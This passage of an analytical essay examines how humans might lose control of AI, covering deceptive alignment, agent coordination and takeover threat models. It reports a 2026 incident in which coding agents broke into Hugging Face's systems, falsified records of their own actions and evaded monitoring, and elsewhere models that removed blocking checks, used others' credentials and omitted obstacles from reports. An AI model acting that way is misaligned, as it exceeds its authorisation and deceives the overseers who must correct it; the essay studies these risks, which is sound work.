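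One reply is that good conduct would be weak evidence of alignment, because a system planning a treacherous turn would obey the law too. Another is that competition might keep AI systems from getting rich, since anyone could train a rival to do the same work for little more than its running costs. A third is that individual weakness may not matter if misaligned systems can defeat humanity together and divide what they take. By then, human labour might be worth almost nothing to those systems, while the land and metal in cities would still be valuable. In human history, weaker groups with valuable land have often done badly, even when the stronger side was politically divided.

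Defenders of the trade view answer that people don't have to work to be protected. They could own shares and receive pensions, as retired people do now, and AI systems that relied on the same laws would benefit from their enforcement. This seems right while AI systems depend on courts and markets that people also use, but it is much less convincing once they can build their own. A legal system can protect its members' property while denying that protection to everyone else, as those of many colonial governments did. Compromise is therefore most likely early in a gradual transition, when misaligned systems still need people, and people would have to secure any lasting protection then.

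### Can agents police each other?

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests whether AI agents can keep one another aligned when people have no control over them. In its simulation, 100 AI-run farms grow hops or barley, and a hops farm and a barley farm have to trade before either can make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every farm's decisions, guided by that farm's constitution, a short list of written principles.

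In every round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. Farms that invest more are more likely to win the new farms, and each new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that wins it. The farms also revise their constitutions after each round based on what they have learned, so generous principles can weaken. Chassang ran each starting constitution ten times, for 100 rounds each time.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units of beer sent to people | Trades completed |
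|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: send people at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer: also refuse partners who don't commit to sharing | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer: also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer: relax these rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

By refusing to trade with selfish farms, the norm enforcers got people a larger share of the beer than the plain enforcers did. But they turned down so many trades that people received hardly any more beer in total.

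Chassang's theory explains why the simpler rules fail. If every farm punishes selfish partners but not lenient ones, a farm that stops punishing loses nothing and may gain some trades. Leniency spreads, and selfish farms can then invade. Norm enforcers prevent this by refusing to deal with anyone whose rules are weaker than theirs, which works well against a few invaders.

It stops working against many. Suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to people and trade only with their own kind, which leaves the selfish farms to trade among themselves. Let u be the selfish share of the population. The selfish farms succeed in trading with probability u and invest everything, while the enforcers succeed with probability 1 − u and invest half. Selfish farms therefore grow faster when

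u > 0.5 × (1 − u)

or once they exceed a third of the population. From then on, the boycott does more harm to the farms that enforce it. Small random changes will eventually push the population over that line, and they are much less likely to push it back. In a simplified version with ten farms and very rare changes, Chassang's formula gives norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the population in the long run.

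His pragmatic farms are designed to survive this. In the theory, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer while in a minority, and resume sharing and enforcement only once they have a safe majority. Real agents couldn't easily count how many others shared their principles, so in the simulation he gave the farms the average share of beer sent to people in the last round. The simulated farms still sent 30% of their beer when a partner didn't share. They did better than the other farms, but with ten runs of each kind, the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain.

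Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and with the first three it averaged only about 6% over the last 20 rounds. There are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. The decline might be slower elsewhere, because Chassang had farms turn over rapidly to keep costs down. But the results also look better than they should, because each farm can read its partner's constitution before it trades. An AI company can publish the principles it trains into a model, but outsiders can't easily check that those principles guide every decision. In the theoretical form of the pragmatic strategy, people would also receive nothing until the pragmatists regained their majority, and they might not survive that long.

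### How many stubborn agents does it take?

Misaligned agents might also convert aligned ones instead of outgrowing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of language-model agents, usually 24 per group. The agents played in pairs, each choosing a letter of the alphabet and gaining points if the two letters matched. Each group soon settled on one letter. The researchers then introduced a few agents that always chose a different one.

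In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to convert everyone else. Among the AI agents, the minority needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. The 2% result came from groups of 48, so it means one agent. Some groups abandoned their letter without any committed agents present.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen in much larger groups. In one case with a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could move the population from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. An attacker can sometimes avoid a high threshold by moving the group to a third word first, although fewer than a tenth of these two-step routes reduced the total number of committed agents required. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026)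 found that the committed minority could be smallest when its members were the best-connected agents in a network.

The unequal thresholds could work in people's favour. If an aligned convention were the stronger one, a few committed aligned agents could restore it, while misaligned agents would need a majority to overturn it.

However, stubborn agents don't always win others over. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that making 10% of the agents stubborn hardly changed the groups' average final opinion but made the groups less likely to agree. For one small model, the rate of consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. In a mixed transition, a misaligned minority that couldn't win over the aligned systems might still prevent them from organising a defence.

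None of these percentages estimates how many misaligned agents it would take to corrupt a real population. Neither letter is better, so an agent gives up nothing by switching, whereas developers train aligned models to avoid harm. Ashery and colleagues also built their groups from copies of one model, leaving groups that combine different models to future work. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes their populations as small and their setting as theoretical, and mentions wider doubts about whether simulated groups are realistic. Those doubts matter less here than in research that uses AI agents to stand in for people, because the agents themselves are the subject. The experiments do establish that testing one agent at a time isn't enough, because agents that individually had no preference between two letters reliably developed one as a group.

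The Hugging Face attack was a less controlled test with much more at stake. Chassang quotes the agents' written reasoning from the published investigations, which shows that they reacted in opposite ways to their peers' behaviour. One saw on the message board that others had gained the ability to run code on Hugging Face's machines, called this "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were already doing it. Chassang suggests training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and report it to people, who can't watch every interaction.

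## Does a gradual transition give warnings, and are they acted on?

People who prefer a gradual transition usually argue that it should go wrong in small ways first. If AI systems become only a little more capable each year, the first ones to cheat, escape or steal will mostly be too weak to do lasting harm, and people can study what happened before building the next generation. A model that closely resembles the last one is also less likely to surprise engineers. In a sudden takeover, people may have no chance to learn from the first serious failure.

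The argument works only if dangerous systems fail visibly while they are still weak and people then fix the cause before much stronger systems arrive. Researchers had few real cases to judge this by until 2026, when they got dozens.

### Would a deceptive system give itself away?

Warnings are hardest to get about a system that hides its aims. In the discussion of Hubinger's essay, Shah listed five ways people might get one anyway. Hubinger replied that some of these are less likely if AI systems are alike and can coordinate, and that the others aren't really warning shots.

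| How the warning could arise | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|
| A system too crude to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that stronger systems built the same way would deceive people | This doesn't demonstrate a deceptive model |
| A misaligned system tries to deceive people, bungles it and gets caught | Less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle |
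| A capable misaligned system is about to be replaced, so it tries a plan that it expects to fail | Less likely, because the replacement will probably have similar goals |
| A person shows convincingly that a system is misaligned | Just as likely, but the system hasn't harmed anyone yet |
| Another AI system shows it | Less likely, as Shah agreed |

If systems that share an aim do wait for one another, the first defection that people see might be one they can't recover from.

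Shah saw no reason why a deceptive system should also be good at hiding its deception. Hubinger replied that developers would catch a clumsy one in training and not deploy it. Shah counts catching it in training as a warning. He gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. It harmed nobody, but it influenced how researchers think about badly chosen rewards, and OpenAI still used it in 2026 to help explain the attack on Hugging Face.

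Hubinger's argument also requires every copy to keep waiting, and today's models don't behave that consistently from one run to the next. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of acting too soon on any given day, at least one would almost certainly do so within a week. More consistent models would slip less often, and a slip helps only if somebody notices it and understands what it means.

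### When people learn the wrong lesson

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who have compared takeover scenarios, point out that a quick fix can postpone a failure until more is at stake. Suppose a bank's trading agent hides its losses, and the bank retrains it on the cases its auditors found. The agent may become honest, or it may learn to hide losses where the auditors don't look. Either way the complaints stop, and the bank gives the agent more money to manage. If it is still hiding losses, the next failure will be larger.

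Small disasters can also weaken the institutions that are supposed to learn from them. A government coping with mass unemployment or a cyberattack has less money and attention for regulating AI, and may lose public trust. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path relies on the same mechanism. A series of survivable failures could therefore leave people less prepared, especially if they have no time to recover in between.

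Gradual progress also makes it harder to know when to stop. Physicists checked whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others later checked whether CERN's particle collider could cause a catastrophe. Both checks were reassuring, so nobody knows whether a more worrying result would have stopped either project. But any danger would have begun at a definite moment, when somebody set off the bomb or switched on the collider, so it was obvious when to check.

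AI development has few moments like that. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that is more than 5% riskier than the one before. Twenty releases in a row could each be 4% riskier and still pass, and the last would be more than twice as risky as the original. A fixed limit on a model's total risk would prevent this, if somebody could measure that risk.

People also become less watchful as they get used to a technology. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand, so most users would never notice if one were occasionally off by a little. Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that AI is safe, but it also makes people who still worry look alarmist, even if the danger is growing. However, people use nuclear power routinely and still accept that it needs strict safety rules. A visible accident might lead them to accept such rules for AI too.

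### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the nearest thing to such an accident so far. The first signs came two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
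| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
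| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either didn't know about the message board in early July or didn't understand its significance.

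Hugging Face reacted to the attack faster than OpenAI, which had developed the agents involved. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face also disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did.

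The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They found a way to cheat, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents had reached their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

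METR also found agents researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. This is a bad sign for learning from failures, because investigators need accurate records to work out what happened.

METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover most of the earlier signs or OpenAI's own response. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the remaining data was so extensive that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts are probably about right, but conclusions about the motives of the agents under investigation are less certain.

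### Loss of control or poor security?

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It says capable agents can now get round technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. OpenAI also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, which suggests that the behaviour wasn't limited to one test.

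The other reading is ordinary negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI already had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning, but didn't run it on those tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

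The choice of tasks made things worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the agents had been able to stop and report that a task was impossible, they might never have looked for another way out.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). That makes a plot to seize power unlikely, but it isn't very reassuring, because the agents did the damage anyway.

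Both readings can be true, since OpenAI was careless and its agents also did things nobody had asked them to do. But if poor security at one company were the whole explanation, such incidents should have become rare once OpenAI tightened its controls. California's lawsuit against the company alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

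Anthropic has also disclosed four break-ins by its own models, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. So many cases suggest a shared cause, most likely training that rewards agents for results without checking carefully enough how they got them. But many of the best-documented cases happened in tests with safeguards switched off or reduced, so they are weaker evidence about the products customers use.

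Each side also has an interest in promoting its own interpretation. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI told its critics that all the big developers face these risks and that the lawsuit singles out one company. A state that wants a court to order changes has reason to emphasise what the company did wrong.

### Pauses, promises and a lawsuit

OpenAI acted fairly quickly once it understood what had happened. By 25 July, five days after linking its agents to the attack, it had stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a wider slowdown. It cited the attack and early evidence that its next flagship model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules.

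For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The Critical level is the kind of fixed limit that a long series of small steps can't slip past. It helped prompt a slowdown but didn't prevent the release of Astra, which began in September.

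Competitors didn't all follow. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies limited or slowed some releases, but Axios observed that "neither is stopping". The leading developers did sign a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, but a company can pace itself without ever halting a training run.

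OpenAI's new internal rules are more specific. They require monitoring of written reasoning whenever the company trains or tests tool-using agents at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff investigated an alert but left the test running. In mid-September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

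On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports. The same day it announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Five days may be enough to close a known security gap, but it is very little time to find out why agents keep looking for gaps.

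OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a document published on 18 November, OpenAI said it had delayed the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and it acknowledged pauses in internal training, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Giving up a planned release was a real sacrifice, but a successor was on sale within about seven weeks of the first reports.

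The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, but it contributed to one concrete change. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the accord to new agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and another, METR, will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. But the evaluators' independence is limited. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

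States have more power to compel companies. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state laws on public nuisance and unfair competition that are much older than AI agents. Bonta alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests but had publicly reported only 27 of those cases, and that it answered an official request for information with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and points to its published investigation and stronger monitoring. A court has to decide which account is right and whether OpenAI must change how it tests its models.

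### Can people still read the warnings?

Much of OpenAI's response depends on reading what agents write while they reason, and newer models may be making that harder. OpenAI's safety document for the November models, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. Both November models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

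These results closely fit Clarke and Martin's worry about quick fixes, but they don't show that the fixes made the models more evasive. Greater general ability could also explain the evasiveness. Monitors that watched both the models' reasoning and their actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The published comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 behaves better than the model OpenAI shelved.

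Some of the people who build these systems are also worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on a dangerously fast-growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main concerns: training can teach models to game their rewards, and the most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Some sources thought developers could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

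Anonymous sources may not represent their colleagues, and outsiders can't check their claims about unreleased models. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants to slow down. Two days before the article appeared, he argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Axios that safety measures might delay their releases. Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training, but neither company announced a general halt.

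Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In early December, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) described an OpenAI post which said that each generation of models is better at recognising tests. In a study that OpenAI cites, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one would expect a model that knows it is being tested to behave better than usual.

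The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Test results can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only six models and the matching was approximate.

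OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors to search for failures. These auditors found models that used other people's login credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. In a separate case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it treated them as messages. The agent was apparently trying to obey, but it still removed a warning system. A mistake like this by a harmless agent could make people lose track of a dangerous one.

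### How much did a year of warnings achieve?

Companies acted faster than governments. OpenAI announced its training pause four weeks after its 21 July announcement and its new monitoring rules after five weeks. The White House accord came after ten weeks and can't compel anyone. California's lawsuit came after almost 17 weeks and hasn't yet forced any changes.

OpenAI also seems to have become quicker to respond. Its staff first noticed the agents' messages in May, and it made its public announcement about eight weeks later, in July. After the alleged escape on 20 September, it announced a pause within five days. Those are only two cases, and if California's figures are right, the public hadn't heard about roughly two-thirds of the incidents, so the ones OpenAI disclosed quickly may not be typical.

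Better monitoring and faster shutdowns are useful even if nobody fully understands why the agents misbehave. But most improvements so far help people catch bad behaviour, and there is much less evidence that the models have become less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI is developing training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible, which might address the cause. Its November models have similar alignment scores, so there is no clear evidence of a benefit yet.

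The companies also gave up little compared with what a more serious warning might require. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and it kept releasing new models. Nobody knows whether they would stop for a year, particularly if a competitor carried on. A separate problem is whether they could still shut their systems down if the rest of the economy relied on them.

The dispute between Shah and Hubinger remains open. The Hugging Face agents coordinated and tried to falsify records, so Shah was right that clumsy systems can expose themselves. But those agents were trying to pass a test and left tens of thousands of messages behind, while Hubinger was worried about systems with a shared long-term aim and the patience to wait. If such systems had existed in 2026 and waited successfully, the year's record might have looked the same.

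The number of reported incidents doesn't show whether AI is getting safer, either. Suppose 90 incidents happen in one year and monitors catch 30% of them, so people hear of 27. If developers then improve both their models and their monitors, there might be 50 incidents the next year, with monitors catching 80% of them. People would hear of 40, and the problem would seem to have grown by almost half. METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. If companies also logged how many runs they had monitored, and how closely, outsiders could compare one year with the next.

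## How does the chance to intervene shrink in each case?

Catching a misbehaving AI system is useful only while people can still stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the term *correction* for when people notice that a system is gaining power in ways they didn't intend and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. If staff at a laboratory see an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, they can easily shut it down. But once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, people may be unable to find every copy.

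Carlsmith doesn't think such a system would be certain to win. It would probably need money, computers, and either robots or people to do physical work. Some of its preparations could be hard to hide, such as building a chip factory, which costs billions of dollars. Its chances would depend on how capable it is compared with the resistance it meets, and its opponents would probably have better defences than today's, including aligned AI.

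A frightening failure could strengthen that resistance. Companies might recall products, and governments might agree to bans that had seemed impossible. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But he also mentions climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments took up the issue at the highest level in the late 1960s. He grants that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. That is probably true of a failed takeover attempt, but the harms of a gradual transition could be as diffuse as those of carbon dioxide.

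Correction mostly fails because people run out of time or because it requires too great a sacrifice. If AI capability rises very fast, people get little practice with small failures before they face a large one. If safe systems are more expensive or less capable than risky ones, a disadvantage researchers call an *alignment tax*, careful developers lose ground to careless ones even when everybody knows about the danger. People mainly lack time in a sudden takeover, whereas in a gradual transition they have plenty of time but must sacrifice more and more to intervene.

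### Acting before a sudden takeover

Finding out what is happening can take days. In July 2026, OpenAI needed a week to work out that the agents Hugging Face had cut off were its own. Those agents weren't trying to hold on to power, and a system that was might succeed in less than a week. *Infinite Potential*, from the US research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

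In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher calls the last good opportunity to act the *self-exfiltration window*. During this window, a highly capable system has just begun to operate independently, but it still depends on computers that people can identify because it hasn't yet spread or built spare infrastructure. He expects the window to be small and doesn't estimate how many hours or days it would last.

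People are in a much stronger position to intervene early on, when only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Those models run in large data centres, so regulators know whom to watch and engineers know which machines to switch off. It also helps if the danger comes from a single model, because everyone can then look for the same weights. These advantages may not last. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leaders, models with a capability that three companies have this year could be running on thousands of private servers next year.

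Developers can limit what a model is able to do without understanding its aims. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at where a system will work, what it could affect from there, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system that plans repairs for a power company needs to read maintenance records but not operate the switches, so the company shouldn't give it permission to operate them. Granting a system only the permissions it needs is an old principle in computer security, and it protects against accidents as well as hidden aims.

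Every restriction makes a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to push people to grant more and more access until society reaches a *state of vulnerability*. AI systems would then have, or be able to get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggered it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so even a complete solution to alignment wouldn't remove the danger.

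Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society would eventually face such a threat, and say that people would have to keep the vulnerability permanently in check. That seems right about malfunctions in general, since something always breaks eventually, but it is less convincing about catastrophic ones. Aircraft parts fail regularly, but aircraft rarely crash, because engineers design them to withstand a single failure. The argument is also purely theoretical, and Stix and colleagues don't attach a probability to it.

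### After a system has spread

If people don't intervene in time, the remaining options are poor. Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, choosing measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

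Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the system to spread and for its copies to coordinate. One way is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in US territory, run its 13 root servers. But many other servers store the same records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

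Cutting physical connections would be more thorough but much harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest would take other routes. Any of these shutdowns would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the search.

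The third option is to send other software after the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would track it down and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet. A hunter kept under human control might be too restricted to beat the rogue AI, but it could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could.

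Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that people must prevent the situation from arising. He assumed a very bad case, in which the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, threatens large numbers of people and can survive without human maintenance. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which he says would probably be better where people know the targets. His results are therefore a reason to doubt a late response, but not an early one.

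Even a successful containment might not end the threat. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program detects that governments are lifting their restrictions, it reassembles the pieces and restarts the system, which has learned from its first attempt. Running a large model that way would probably be very slow. But authorities couldn't rule out a restart, so they would have to choose between leaving networks off for longer and risking a second attack.

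### Losing control without a decisive event

In a gradual transition, people may keep every legal power to intervene but see less and less reason to use it. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* attributes this to the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A government can measure how satisfied citizens say they are, and a company can measure its customers' wealth on paper. AI systems get very good at raising those figures. It is harder to measure whether people's lives are better or whether they still control their money, and these questions get less attention. Because the figures look excellent, people see no crisis to respond to.

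In Christiano's later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people get more warning and respond sensibly. For instance, an automated factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent results that don't correspond to any revenue. People find out, install better sensors and penalise collusion in training. These repairs work for a while, and everyone becomes more confident. But the systems are still learning to make the world look good, and eventually the easiest way to do that is to control the sensors. By then people have hardly any other way to see what is going on.

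Christiano describes this as a story rather than a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales.

The systems in Critch's Production Web have the crudest goal of any in these stories. They maximise output without trying to win human approval, and eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. This harm would be much more visible than the harm in Christiano's stories, so only very strong competition would explain why companies and governments carried on.

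The stories suggest that the further a system's goal is from what people want, the more obvious its early failures are, but the sooner it has a reason to do something irreversible. When the goal is closer to what people want, they have more time to intervene but less reason to think they need to. A gradual transition therefore wouldn't necessarily give people both plenty of time and clear warning signs.

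People can lose control in this way even if no AI system is hostile. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists about 30 general ways oversight can fail. One is over-trust, in which the people in charge grow confident because a system has performed well and stop checking its work. In another, they see exactly what the system is doing, but their idea of a threat doesn't include the harm it causes. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 detailed scenarios, then verified and grouped them, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often.

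Gruetzemacher calls the long-term version *slow capture*. Over several years, important sectors come to depend on AI, people lose the skills to manage without it, and oversight weakens. He treats this as accidental loss of control, for which he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic shutoffs like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge or shut down a nuclear reactor when it exceeds safe limits. These would work well for a runaway interaction between trading agents, but slow capture would not trip them because nothing in it happens fast enough.

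A rule about the level of dependence on AI might work better. A regulator could require every hospital to show once a year that it can treat patients for a week without AI, and forbid further automation in any hospital that fails. The test would be expensive and unpopular, especially after several years without problems.

Warning scales have a similar blind spot. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, proposes one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 2 includes isolated incidents with AI systems in everyday use. At level 4 the incidents are widespread, with evidence of deliberate concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. In its *Q&A* (2026), IST borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt to say that people would lose control "Gradually, and then suddenly". But the scale is based on incidents, and there might be none before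 the sudden stage if AI did an entire profession's work so well that its members forgot how to do it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of erosion could be hard to reverse because it would remove one reason governments, economies and cultures serve people, which is that they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would lose that reason to look after people's interests. People would still have votes and property, but much less bargaining power if somebody ignored those rights. Oil-rich states are an imperfect precedent, since a government that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes is often less accountable to its citizens.

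This result can come about even if nobody wants it. A company that keeps its human managers may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to automate can be reasonable and even popular. Losses in one area also make losses in other areas harder to repair, since voters who have lost their economic importance may have less influence over the government that regulates the economy.

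Critics answer that people wouldn't be so passive. If everyone had an AI adviser that acted in their interests, the advisers could point out the danger early and help people organise against it. People could also own the automated companies and vote for a share of the profits. On this view, aligning AI systems with their users solves most of the problem and leaves the rest to ordinary politics.

Kulveit replied in a later essay that such answers often move the problem instead of solving it, as in a shell game. When he asks what will keep the economy serving people, his critics point to the state. When he asks about the state, they point to some other institution, though AI would be changing all of them at once. This is a fair criticism of plans that rely on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that every safeguard must fail together, and good advisers could strengthen several of them.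 In a mixed transition, though, some advisers would be misaligned, and one that had learned to please its user would be unlikely to tell him that he was gradually losing influence.

Emergency planners disagree on whether to include human disempowerment. Gruetzemacher counts it as a type of loss of control, while Stix and colleagues left it out of their analysis because its nature is uncertain. Leaving it out is understandable in a practical handbook, but it means that planners prepare least for the danger that develops most slowly.

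### Telling the systems apart

In a mixed population, people have to find out which systems to stop, a problem they don't face with a single rogue system or a uniformly misaligned population. Suppose a million copies are in use, 1% of them (10,000) are misaligned, and a test catches 95% of the misaligned copies but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

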